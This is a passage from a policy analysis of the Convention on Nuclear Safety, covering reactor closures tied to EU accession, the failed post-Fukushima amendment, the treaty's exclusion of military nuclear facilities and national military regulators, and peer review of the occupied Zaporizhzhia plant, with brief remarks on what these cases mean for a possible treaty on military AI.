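Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had permanently shut eight old Soviet-designed reactors by the time GAO reported in 2010. Lithuania's two were RBMKs. Bulgaria's four and Slovakia's two were VVER-440s of the model 230, an early pressurised-water design that experts also considered inherently unsafe. The three countries closed them because the EU had made closure a condition of membership. EU officials told GAO that nobody had intended the Convention to close such reactors. The State Department agreed, and said that a country's own regulator should have the power to shut a plant.

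Russia has two reactors of the same model, Kola 1 and 2. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Russia* notes that the EU paid to shut this model early in other countries, whereas Russia has twice extended the licences of Kola 1 and 2. Russia, Bulgaria and Slovakia all belonged to the Convention, had the same Article 6 duties and reported to the same meetings. The obvious difference is that Bulgaria and Slovakia wanted to join the EU.

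Russia may also have been better able to upgrade these reactors, because it inherited the organisations that designed them. The closures do not prove that the eight reactors were beyond repair. Membership was worth far more to the applicants than a few old power stations, so they might have given up a reactor that their engineers believed they could make safe. Pressure of this kind can close a plant whether or not closure is the best technical solution, and it depends on having something that the other government badly wants. The EU had nothing comparable to offer Russia.

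### Ukraine's reservation on the Chernobyl shelter

Ukraine excluded its most difficult site, the ruined reactor at Chernobyl, from the Convention. After the 1986 accident, Soviet workers had enclosed the reactor in a concrete and steel structure known as the Shelter. When Ukraine ratified the Convention in April 1998, it entered a reservation stating that Article 3, which applies the Convention to nuclear installations, would not apply to the Shelter. The text is in the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine explained that no technology existed to make the Shelter environmentally safe, that nobody had worked out what meeting the Convention's requirements would involve, and that it was relying on foreign help.

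Austria objected a year later, arguing that the reservation jeopardised the Convention's object and purpose, which is the ground on which general treaty law forbids a reservation. But Austria said that the Convention still applied between the two countries. The reservation stayed in place, so the Convention, which governments wrote because of Chernobyl, does not cover the wrecked reactor there.

Austria had a good argument, since a safety treaty loses much of its value if each party can exempt its worst site. Ukraine could instead have reported that it did not comply and described its plans, as the drafters expected of governments in that position. But the reservation was unusually candid. Ukraine stated publicly that it could not make a dangerous site safe, while Japan made no such admission about its tsunami defences. Ukraine risked little by saying so, because everyone knew about the Shelter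 and the admission supported its request for money.

The money came from outside the Convention. GAO put the cost of a new structure over the Shelter at $1.2 billion as of 2007, of which the United States had pledged $203 million. The war has since damaged that structure. Bellona, an environmental organisation, reported in 2026 that a consortium including the structure's builders said full restoration by 2030 could cost at least €500 million.

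### The attempt to tighten the treaty after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident gave reformers their best chance to add stricter rules to the Convention. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, reports that Russia and Switzerland initially proposed making IAEA reviews and safety standards compulsory. The IAEA had similar ideas. China, India and the United States, among others, rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty, much as most governments had rejected enforcement in 1993. At a special meeting in 2012, the parties set up a working group to list ways of strengthening the Convention and to consider amendments "where necessary", according to the IAEA.

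Switzerland then tried a narrower approach, proposing in December 2013 to add two sentences to Article 18, on design and construction. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety conference report, the first sentence would have required plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The second said that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

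The parties debated the proposal at the sixth review meeting in spring 2014, and two-thirds of those present and voting decided to call a diplomatic conference on it. Every EU member supported this, according to ASN, the French nuclear regulator. American officials felt ambushed by the vote, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. By October, American and Russian envoys were working together against the amendment, although relations between their countries were at their worst since the Cold War. Russia had supported compulsory reviews three years earlier, but a review would not have required it to bring its RBMKs up to the standard of new reactors.

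Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now head of the IAEA, chaired a working group that met eight times before the conference. Its members agreed to proceed by consensus, which gave each a veto. Grossi concluded that the amendment could not pass and drafted a declaration to replace it. On 9 February 2015, delegates from 71 of the 77 parties adopted the Vienna Declaration unanimously. Diplomats quoted by The Japan Times (2015) said the United States had derailed the amendment.

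| | What it asks of existing plants | Legal force | What it says about closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | All reasonably practicable improvements, as a matter of urgency | Binding | Plans "should" follow if upgrading is impossible; the state decides when |
| Swiss amendment | Appropriate improvements, guided by the same objectives as for new plants | Would have bound the parties that ratified it | Nothing |
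| Vienna Declaration | Regular safety assessments, and timely improvements that are reasonably practicable or achievable | Not binding | Nothing |

### The case against the amendment

American officials argued that an amendment would take years and divide the parties, and they doubted that every party would ratify it. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reports that a senior State Department official compared the amendment to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen. The official warned that the dispute would distract governments from real safety problems and damage the Convention.

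The warning about delay was reasonable. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties, or 58 of the 77. Hibbs points to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, whose parties agreed in 2005 on an amendment that was still not in force ten years later. It took effect in 2016. But slow ratification was not a reason to choose between the two texts, because the parties could have adopted the declaration at once and let the amendment take effect when enough of them had ratified it.

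Cost was more contentious. In Hibbs's account, opponents said plainly that older plants would have to close because modern safety features would cost too much or would not fit. Yet Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the US regulator, told two senators in a letter that reports attributing American opposition to the cost of upgrades were "not correct" (NRC, 2014). She added that the parties had already revised the Convention's guidance by consensus to deal with many of the concerns raised by Fukushima.

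Whatever the American motive, the sums were large. Bloomberg reported that the French utility EDF was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for its 59 reactors, including reinforced bunkers for backup power. US companies expected to spend about $3 billion on portable generators and cooling reserves for roughly 100 reactors. That is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. Matching French spending per reactor would have cost American operators about $19 billion more, when cheap natural gas was already hurting them.

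The Swiss text did not clearly demand this, because it asked only for "appropriate" improvements. It also provided no inspectors or penalties, but a binding rule can cause problems for a government even if nobody enforces it. According to Bloomberg, the United States feared that the amendment would make it look less serious about safety than Europe, and opponents of nuclear power could have cited the amendment against a plant that needed a licence extension.

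India objected that the Convention did not need new text to keep up with new knowledge. Its regulator, AERB, said in *India Supports the International Initiative to enhance Nuclear Safety* that the review process already had enough built-in ways to do so. AERB pointed out that it had begun reviewing its own requirements soon after the 2012 meeting and had since issued new codes on siting and reactor design. This is a fair example of a country learning without a treaty amendment, but it is less reassuring about a country that does not want to learn, which was the problem Switzerland hoped to solve.

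### The case for it

Switzerland wanted governments to keep improving old plants instead of holding them to the standards from when they opened. Swiss and EU law already had similar requirements, so Switzerland and its European supporters had less to lose from the rule and could show that it was workable. Hibbs notes that European regulators had made plant owners upgrade for years, when electricity monopolies could more easily absorb the cost.

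Switzerland decided not to force a vote. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, explained that winning one would have been counterproductive. States without reactors and states that already had such rules would have accepted the amendment, but the United States, China and India could have refused to ratify it, leaving a large number of the world's reactors outside the stricter rules. Wanner called the declaration a success because it covered everyone and took effect at once.

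The French regulator, ASN, took the opposite view. Its *Diplomatic Conference of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2015) described the declaration as a political statement that added nothing to the parties' legal obligations and fell short of the challenge posed by Fukushima. It warned that the world could end up with two tiers of nuclear safety, strict in Europe and looser elsewhere.

France was right about the law. Two tiers already existed, and Switzerland was probably right that a vote would not have removed them. The amendment would have bound mainly the countries that did not need it, and the same problem arises when a restraint obligation is added to any treaty that states joined because it had none.

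### What the Vienna Declaration changed

The declaration did make the reports more specific. Starting with the seventh review meeting in 2017, each party was to describe the safety improvements it planned for existing plants, and reviewers could use the declaration's principles as a reference. A reviewer can therefore ask when a particular upgrade will be finished and ask again three years later.

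The parties reaffirmed the principles at their 2023 meeting. In 2026 they recalled that commitment and stated that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with it, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety summary. This is weak evidence that reactors are safer, because governments wrote the reports about themselves. The statement is also compatible with a 50-year life for Leningrad 4, because the declaration calls only for improvements that are reasonably practicable or achievable, and Russia can say that it has made them.

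### Did peer review prepare the ground for closure?

A defender of the Convention could still give peer review some credit for the eight closures. On this view, the meetings helped build a shared technical opinion about the worst reactors and strengthened the regulators responsible for them, and pressure from the EU then led to the closures. Some of what officials told GAO about stronger regulators fits this view, as does the EU's use of the Convention's review procedure to assess the applicants' plants.

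The dates weaken much of this argument. The State Department's warning about older Soviet-designed reactors dates from May 1995, more than a year before the Convention took effect and almost four years before the first review meeting. Western governments did not need national reports to identify the reactors that worried them. By GAO's count, the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had also contributed $1.9 billion, separately from the Convention, to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors.

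Peer review also cannot explain why some reactors closed and others did not. If review had been enough to persuade a government to close reactors, Russia should have faced similar pressure over Kola 1 and 2 and its RBMKs, but Russia extended their licences. Review may still have made closure easier where the EU demanded it, by giving the countries applying to join regulators who could plan a safe shutdown.

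Better evidence for the Convention would be an example of a government closing a reactor because of its peers' criticism, with no reward on offer. GAO's report contains no such example, although the officials GAO interviewed were mostly keen to praise the Convention. One could be hidden in the confidential sessions, whose secrecy the former French envoy Jean-Pierre Clausner called "shocking" in a 2005 document that Bloomberg obtained. But a government that had closed a plant on its peers' advice would have little reason to keep that secret.

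## How treaties and governments treat military nuclear facilities

The Convention lets other governments question Russia about its Chernobyl-type reactors, but not about the reactors in its submarines or the plants that service its warheads. A treaty on military AI would have to cover military equipment, which the Convention leaves out, so it matters why governments left it out and what they do about its safety instead.

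### What the definition leaves out

The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, which excludes naval reactors and weapons factories. The word "civil" also excludes reactors on land that make plutonium for weapons or train naval crews. The limit to power plants excludes many civil facilities too, such as research reactors and reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium and uranium from used fuel.

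The Convention does not define "civil". A government department can own a civil plant, even if the same department makes nuclear weapons. In its letter in the U.S. Senate papers, the State Department counted an experimental reactor called EBR-II as covered, although it came under the Department of Energy, which also produces American warheads. The purpose of a reactor therefore seems to matter more than its owner. A reactor that made plutonium for weapons and also supplied a town with electricity would be hard to classify, and in practice its own government would decide. (A civil plant that foreign troops occupy is still a civil plant.)

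### Why the negotiators stopped at civil power plants

In GAO's 1993 interviews, officials from all 24 countries agreed that the treaty should cover civil power plants. Officials from seven countries, including the United States, wanted it to cover nothing else. Officials from 16 wanted a broader treaty, and one country had no final position. Those 16 most often wanted to add radioactive waste disposal. Some mentioned reprocessing, the transport of nuclear material, research reactors or military facilities, but GAO did not record how many named each. The interviews therefore don't show whether a majority wanted military facilities reviewed. GAO interviewed officials from all five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), but it identified only the American position on the treaty's scope.

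Supporters of a broader treaty argued that a nuclear accident is dangerous wherever it starts. Those who wanted a narrower one replied that power plants posed the most serious risk, and American officials added that governments could agree sooner if the treaty covered only those plants.

The argument about risk is partly right. The State Department later defended it to Clinton by pointing to the stored energy and radioactive material in a civil power plant, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller. But the argument does not justify limiting the convention to "civil" plants. Britain's worst reactor accident, the Windscale fire of 1957, happened in a reactor that made plutonium for weapons. Negotiators who cared only about the size of the danger could have covered every reactor above a certain power, whoever owned it.

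The wish to conclude a treaty quickly explains why military facilities were left out in 1994 better than it explains why they have been left out since. Many of the 16 told GAO that they might accept a narrow treaty as a first step if later conventions covered other facilities, and an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the United States would take an active part in those conventions. Governments concluded a treaty on the most popular addition, spent fuel and radioactive waste, only three years later, in 1997. They have never concluded one on the safety of military reactors or weapons plants.

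Secrecy is the obvious reason for leaving military facilities out of the 1994 Convention, but this is only an inference. None of the officials whose views on scope GAO reported gave it as a reason, and neither did the State Department when it explained the treaty to Clinton. "Early agreement" may have been a polite way of referring to secrecy, since military facilities would have slowed the talks mainly because governments did not want to discuss them. But Article 27 lets a party withhold information on national security grounds, so the negotiators could have included military reactors and relied on that article to protect their secrets. They may have thought that reports with so much missing would be useless, or objected to any obligation to report to other countries on their armed forces.

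In April 1993, an accident at a reprocessing plant in a Russian military complex gave the negotiators a reason to reconsider the military exclusion. GAO pointed out a few weeks later that the draft treaty would not have covered the plant. But the draft left out all reprocessing plants, including civil ones, so this is weaker evidence about the military exclusion than it seems. Still, the negotiators did not widen the treaty in the year they had left.

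India signed the Convention on 20 September 1994, the day it opened for signature, and objected in a public declaration that such a treaty "should cover all nuclear power plants, civil and military". It also expressed hope that the safety of military plants would receive attention. The declaration appears in an IAEA circular of April 1997. In the Dutch government's treaty database, no other party's declaration on the Convention mentions military plants.

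India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so a broader treaty would have affected its own programme as well as other countries'. But India gave up little by making the declaration, because the text was already final and India did not offer to report on its own military reactors, although the Convention did not prohibit this. India had also long objected to treaties that treat the five recognised nuclear-weapon states differently from other countries.

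### Notice of military accidents

The 1986 convention on early notification covers more military activity than the Convention on Nuclear Safety. A party must promptly warn the IAEA and the countries at risk if an accident releases radioactive material that could affect safety in another state. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a briefing on the response to Chernobyl, this duty extends to military facilities and to power reactors on naval vessels, but giving notice of nuclear weapons accidents and weapons tests is voluntary.

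GAO found that the five nuclear-weapon states did not want this treaty to oblige them to release sensitive information about minor accidents with their weapons. That makes it more likely that secrecy was also a motive eight years later, when governments drew up a treaty that would have required much more information.

That reason is odd, though, because the duty applies only to accidents whose effects could cross a border, and a minor accident with a warhead would seldom have such effects. The five may have worried about borderline cases. The treaty does not define how large a release has to be, and the State Department opposed a definition because it thought one could discourage prompt reporting. France and Italy feared that without one, a government could delay reporting by deciding for itself that a release was not significant.

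All five made voluntary statements that they would also report accidents the treaty does not require them to report. Britain repeated its promise when it ratified the treaty in 1990. Its declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, commits it to notify the IAEA and affected states "in practice" of an accident to military facilities or equipment that could have effects abroad. The other four only rejected compulsory procedures for settling disputes in their declarations.

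Several governments thought the nuclear-weapon states' promises were not enough. India called the treaty defective because it did not oblige those states to report accidents with weapons. Saudi Arabia wanted notice of every accident, including military ones, even if the effects stayed inside one country. Mauritius regretted that the treaty did not cover emergencies involving nuclear weapons. Still, India ratified the treaty because of what it called the "solemn assurances" of the five nuclear-weapon states, and Egypt and Sri Lanka declared that they interpreted its scope in light of those assurances.

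The best-known example of such a notice came before the treaty was in force. On 3 October 1986, a week after it opened for signature, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion on the Soviet submarine K-219 north of Bermuda. The Soviet government told the United States that day. The submarine, which carried about 30 nuclear warheads, sank three days later. In a transcript of Soviet leaders' discussion after the sinking, published by the National Security Archive (2016), Mikhail Gorbachev says that President Reagan had thanked the Soviet Union for its openness, and proposes informing the Americans and the IAEA again.

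Some of the leaders worried that the Americans would salvage parts of the submarine to learn about its design. The head of the navy reassured them that it was too old to be of interest. Under the earlier model of disclosure, sharing the information carried little risk because a rival could gain little from it. Gorbachev also had much to gain from openness, because secrecy about Chernobyl had recently embarrassed the Soviet Union and he was about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik. A government with a newer submarine and no upcoming summit might have kept quiet. It is unclear whether any of the five has since used the voluntary clause for an accident with a weapon.

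### An opt-in that no party seems to have used

The Joint Convention, the 1997 treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, has the most detailed military clause of the three. It works much like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, with national reports and review meetings, and is also an incentive convention by its own description. The text is in the IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (2006).

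Under Article 3, the treaty covers spent fuel and waste from military or defence programmes only if the state that owns the material declares it or permanently transfers it to a purely civil programme. Spent fuel from a submarine therefore normally stays outside the review while the navy stores it and comes under the review if a civil agency takes it over permanently. Under the preamble, governments should still manage the excluded material in line with the treaty's objectives, a stronger expectation than the 1994 Convention sets for military reactors.

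| | Early notification (1986) | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Joint Convention (1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a party must do | Warn other states of an accident that could affect them | Report on the safety of its power plants | Report on the safety of its spent fuel and radioactive waste |
| Naval reactors | Covered | Not covered | Spent fuel covered only if the state declares it or transfers it to a civil programme |
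| Nuclear weapons programmes | Notice of weapons accidents is voluntary | Not covered | Waste covered on the same terms as naval fuel |
| How a state can include more | Voluntary notice | No procedure | A declaration |
| Use of that option | Promises by five states; no confirmed notice of a weapons accident | – | No military declaration in the treaty database |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* lists declarations or reservations by eight parties. None of them brings military material under the convention. Japan used a similar option in Article 3 in 2003, for spent fuel at reprocessing plants, so governments do know how to use this kind of clause. A government could also declare military waste in its national report, which the database would not show, so the absence of a formal declaration is strong but not conclusive evidence that no party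 has included military material.

The amount of waste from a weapons programme can indicate how much plutonium a country has made, and used naval fuel may reveal something about the reactor it came from. Waste should still be one of the easier parts of a programme to discuss, because it is no use in a war and every nuclear power has to store it for a very long time. The transfer rule avoids part of the secrecy problem because the owner chooses when to give up the material, which may be less sensitive by then.

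### The US Navy regulates its own reactors

Governments that refuse to discuss military safety with other countries may still work hard on it at home. In the United States, an office called Naval Reactors, which belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers from design to disposal. Its director is an admiral who serves an eight-year term, long enough to outlast most politicians who might want to compromise on safety.

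Naval Reactors also sets the safety rules, and its own staff inspect ships, shipyards and laboratories. The civil regulator does not license the reactors. Naval Reactors decides what to publish. It regularly reports on workers' radiation doses and on monitoring around its bases, but keeps details of reactor design secret.

In 2026, Naval Reactors still both develops the US Navy's reactors and judges whether they are safe, which would be a problem under Article 8 if the Convention covered them. Yet the Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident, and this record is a serious argument against assuming that safety always requires a separate regulator. A small organisation with technically expert leaders and one type of customer may be able to police itself in a way that a ministry with dozens of private operators cannot. But outsiders have to take much of the record on trust, because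 the office that would be responsible for a fault also controls most of the information about it.

### The US weapons plants and their safety board

The United States tried secrecy and self-regulation at its weapons plants too, with much worse results. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximize weapons production. Workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm. Revelations about unsafe operations, together with pressure from workers and local people, led Congress to create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

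The board has five seats, filled by the president, and about 120 staff, including inspectors at the sites, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*. GAO describes it as the only federal agency with independent safety oversight of about 100 defense nuclear facilities. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot order a plant to stop work. For example, the Department of Energy rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River, and the board could only ask for yearly progress reports. It did not receive the one due in April 2026.

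The board's main strength is that it can make problems public. By law it reports to Congress every year and may publish other unclassified reports, according to PolicyRisk's *§2286e Reports*. In October 2025 it finished an investigation of the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers had complained about quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and dismantling. The board identified 19 ways to improve safety.

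The board has since lost much of its access. In January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the energy secretary had delayed some information but had not formally refused any. Six months later, it reported eight explicit refusals and described its difficulties as the most significant in its history. It had been unable to review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. The Department of Energy had also refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at the same plant.

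According to the board, officials justified the eight refusals by saying that meetings were for department staff and contractors only, that documents were "pre-decisional" or for internal use, or that they dealt partly with facilities outside the board's remit. The board did not list classification as a reason for any refusal. Excluding the board has some merit, because staff may discuss a draft more freely without an overseer in the room, much as delegates in Vienna are supposed to speak more freely without the public. But the board's staff had attended some of these meetings for a decade. In some cases the department still supplied slides or censored reports, though the censored passages hid information that the board's staff needed to judge safety.

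The board is also short of members. It has five seats but fell to two members in January 2025 and to one that October, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). GAO had warned that with a single member, the board would lose the power to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year with fewer than three members, the board could offer little more than non-binding advice. The Arms Control Association wrote in autumn 2026 that the White House had still not nominated enough people. On 23 November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

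This is happening as the government tries to increase weapons production. The Arms Control Association believes a new programme, Project Velocity, is meant to weaken safety rules and oversight. The association campaigns for arms control and is not neutral, but the board has raised a similar concern about losing access just as production rises and the rules change. The board says the department cooperated fully for most of the previous three decades. A military overseer can therefore work well for a long time and still depend on the goodwill of the organisation it oversees.

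### Britain's defence nuclear regulator

Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is inside the Ministry of Defence, which also owns the submarines and warheads. The regulator belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, which the defence secretary set up by charter. According to its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), the authority has operational independence, enforces its own regulations and investigates accidents. But the inspectors answer to the same minister as the people they inspect.

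Some safety laws exempt defence activities. Where they do, the defence secretary requires arrangements "at least as good" as those the law would demand, so far as is practicable. This qualification resembles the Convention's "reasonably practicable" and is similarly open to dispute, but the rule still gives inspectors a civil standard to compare military practice with.

The regulator publishes some of its work. In the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2026), which covers April to June, it commits to giving workers and the public information about its inspections. Vulcan, on the north coast of Scotland, is where the navy tested submarine reactors. The regulator shares these reports with a group of local people and organisations, so people living near one military reactor site regularly hear about its inspections, whereas the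 Convention's review of a civil plant is closed to the public.

The civil regulator also reports on defence sites. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025), the chief nuclear inspector noted clear improvements across Ministry of Defence sites in 2024/25. This evidence is useful because it comes from outside the ministry, but it includes little about what inspectors had found before or how far the sites had to improve.

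The UK government now plans to merge the two regulators, while protecting national security. This would move the inspection of submarine reactors out of the ministry that operates the submarines. But the merged body would have less freedom in another respect, because the government is giving the civil regulator a statutory objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. At the next review meeting, other parties to the Convention could reasonably ask whether this objective is compatible with the separation that Article 8 requires for civil plants, though they would still have no right to ask about the submarines.

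### What the military exclusion proves

Governments still care whether their weapons are safe, even though the Convention excludes military facilities. The United States and Britain employ specialists to inspect weapons plants and naval reactors, and some of what they publish is more specific than anything from the Convention's review meetings.

The exclusion is much better evidence that governments do not want other governments to review that work. They could have accepted such a review in 1994 but declined. In 1997 they created a way to volunteer for one, but no government appears to have used it. They did accept a duty to report some military accidents whose effects could reach another country. Radiation detectors abroad would probably reveal such an accident anyway, so a government reveals less by reporting it than by describing the faults that might cause the next one.

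National oversight is not a full substitute for international peer review. The American weapons plants were dangerous for decades while their operators supervised themselves, and a foreign reviewer might have noticed. But foreign reviewers missed the tsunami danger in Japan, even though they had a right to ask about it. In 2026 the US Department of Energy refused to give safety information to another US government agency, for reasons unrelated to foreign spies, which suggests that secrecy towards rivals is only part of the difficulty. A national authority that certified military AI could meet the same resistance from its own defence ministry before any other country saw a report.

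## Review between states at war: the Zaporizhzhia plant

If a report on military AI reached other countries, some of its readers would be rivals or even enemies. Two parties to the Convention, Russia and Ukraine, have been at war since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That March, Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine. They still held it in late November 2026, when the IAEA said it was consulting Moscow and Kyiv about a ceasefire around the site. Neither country has left the Convention, and both took part in the review meetings of March 2023 and April 2026.

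### The 2023 meeting

Ukraine's national report was due in August 2022, five months after the seizure. It arrived late, but Ukraine still sent 275 questions to other parties, according to Euratom (2023). Ukraine also told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its duties because of the war. Euratom listed the articles that Russia was preventing Ukraine from meeting. For example, Ukraine could not maintain its inspection system at the plant or ensure that the plant had enough qualified staff.

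Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, suggested in an opening speech that delegates ask how well the safety treaties served their purpose in wartime. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's 2023 summary contains no answer. In it, the parties mentioned "the situation in Ukraine" and the emergency planning that other countries had done because of it, but not the Zaporizhzhia plant or its seizure.

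Forty-one of the 91 parties objected to the summary in the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). They regretted that it did not accurately reflect the discussions, and said that delegates had talked about the danger to Ukraine's plants in the closed sessions of every country group. The summary, however, needed Russia's consent.

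The Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB, whose head chaired the meeting, was more positive. Its *Nuclear Safety Convention Review Meeting 2023 was successfully concluded* (2023) called the unanimous adoption of the summary a great success in the circumstances. Czechia was also one of the 41 parties that complained about the text. A government could reasonably hold both views if it thought an incomplete summary was better than none.

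The war may also have affected the quality of the answers to written questions. In 2023 the parties noted that some answers had lacked technical substance and warned that this threatened the integrity of the review. They did not name the governments responsible, so these answers may have had nothing to do with the war.

### Two claims to report on one plant

Russia next tried to report on the plant itself. According to Energy Map's *Russia is trying to legalize the occupation of the ZNPP* (2024), the head of Ukraine's regulator, Oleg Korikov, told European regulators that Russia had included the plant in its report under the Joint Convention, the sister treaty on spent fuel and waste. Korikov saw this as an attempt to use international treaties to legalise the occupation. Russia then included the plant in its national report for the 2026 meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, writing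 that it had passed to Russian jurisdiction.

Russia had set out its case in a note of May 2024, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication reçue de la mission permanente de la Fédération de Russie* (2024). It described the plant as Russian property, on the grounds that the region had joined Russia after "referendums" in September 2022. It said a Russian company now operated the plant under Russian law and that decisions by Ukraine's regulator since then had no legal effect. It also pointed out that the reactors were a Soviet design and that Russia held the design documents.

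Russia wrote that its regulator, Rostekhnadzor, had carried out 208 inspections and other checks in 2023. Rostekhnadzor considered the technical condition of the reactors "satisfactory" and the radiation levels "normal". Russia also reported serious damage to the plant's power lines, which it blamed on Ukrainian artillery, and complained that four of the reactors contained American-made fuel, loaded in a way that did not follow the plant's design. These reports are weak evidence of candour because Russia could blame Ukraine for the faults, just as Ukraine could blame Russia when it admitted that it could not meet its obligations.

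Britain replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that under Article 4 only Ukraine had the right to report on the plant. It argued that a report from a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated a plant was not credible, and it asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting.

Article 4 is an odd basis for this argument, because it only requires each party to take the legal and administrative steps needed to carry out its obligations. Article 2's definition is more useful to Britain because it limits each party's duties to plants under its own jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly rejected Russia's annexation in October 2022, so most governments do not accept that the plant is under Russian jurisdiction. Russia could have argued more modestly that whoever physically controls a reactor should account for it. Instead it claimed the territory, which made it almost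 impossible for Ukraine's supporters to accept the report.

Britain had the better legal argument, but accepting it left a practical problem. Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant but could not inspect it. *Ukraine does not have complete information*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, says the Ukrainian side considers itself blocked from monitoring the plant properly. Russia had the information but no accepted right to report it. Outsiders do not know whether any delegate asked Russia about the condition of the plant's cooling pumps, but doing so would have meant treating Russia as the responsible party.

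In December 2025, Rostekhnadzor gave the plant's first reactor a ten-year operating licence. According to Atom Media's *Zaporozhskaya Nuclear Power Plant Receives Rostechnadzor License to Operate Unit 1* (2025), the regulator's head called the licence "a legal and technical confirmation" of the plant's safety and said it opened a special page in the history of nuclear power. This is strange language for a regulator that is supposed to be separate from the industry it supervises. Rostekhnadzor later licensed the second reactor, as World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit* reports.

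In a written statement at the April 2026 meeting, Euratom and 37 states opposed restarting any of the reactors. They argued that the plant lacked enough cooling water, a reliable outside power supply and regular maintenance. Engineers could have examined that disagreement on its merits, but the governments were still arguing about whether the meeting should consider Russia's account at all.

### How the 2026 meeting reached consensus

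In April 2026, Grossi asked delegates to keep to technical matters. He said difficult geopolitical issues belonged in "appropriate fora" and should not undermine the peer review, but he also stressed that nuclear safety must not suffer in armed conflicts. The meeting's president, Faizan Mansoor, also called for a "non-political environment" and linked it to the need for consensus on the summary.

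The request made sense because the parties had no power to decide who owned Zaporizhzhia, and a long quarrel about it would have taken time from the review of other reactors. They also had no control over some of what Ukraine had wanted in 2023. Its delegation had submitted proposals about Russia's membership of the IAEA's Board of Governors, according to Chornobyl NPP's *Joint Review Meeting to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023).

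But Grossi's distinction was hard to apply, because the political act had technical consequences. Ukraine's inspectors could not enter the plant, and shelling kept damaging the lines that supplied its power. The Convention covers both inspection and safe operation. Technical experts also entered the dispute. Two weeks before the meeting, ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European regulators, accused Russia of repeatedly compromising the principles of the Convention in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026).

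The random draw put Russia and Ukraine in different country groups. Russia was in Group 6, while a French commissioner chaired Ukraine's group, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Russia therefore had no vote when Ukraine's group agreed on Ukraine's country review report. Nine of the 13 countries in the group with Ukraine joined the Euratom statement.

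The two countries could not avoid each other in the final plenary, where all the parties had to agree on the public summary. ASNR, the French regulator, reports that the discussion of the president's draft was lively and that much of it concerned Ukraine, on which states took opposing positions. The table compares the resulting 2026 summary with the earlier one.

| | Summary of March 2023 | Summary of April 2026 |
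|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's admission | An unnamed party could only partly fulfil its duties because of armed conflict in its country | An unnamed party could only partly fulfil its duties because it had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict |
| Description of the war | "The situation in Ukraine" | "Armed conflict", with no country named |
| Zaporizhzhia plant | Not mentioned | Mentioned by its initials in a footnote |
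| Disagreement between parties | Not mentioned | The footnote says that some parties made "disagreeing statements", available in the president's report |

The compromise depended on vague wording. The footnote says that the statements concerned "the reporting on ZNPP" (the plant's initials), without saying whose reporting or who disagreed. Russia could read this as meaning Ukraine's account of the plant, and Ukraine could read it as meaning Russia's. The Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, read it as Ukraine could in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which says that a number of countries disagreed with the mention of the plant in "the other country's report".

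Putting the statements in the president's report let each side record its position without asking the other to endorse it. It also kept the substance of the dispute out of the public summary.

Ukraine's supporters still made some progress. In 2026 the parties acknowledged that a state had lost control of a plant, which they had not done in 2023, and Euratom welcomed the mention. But the meeting as a whole never rejected Russia's report, even though Britain had asked it to.

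### Did the review survive?

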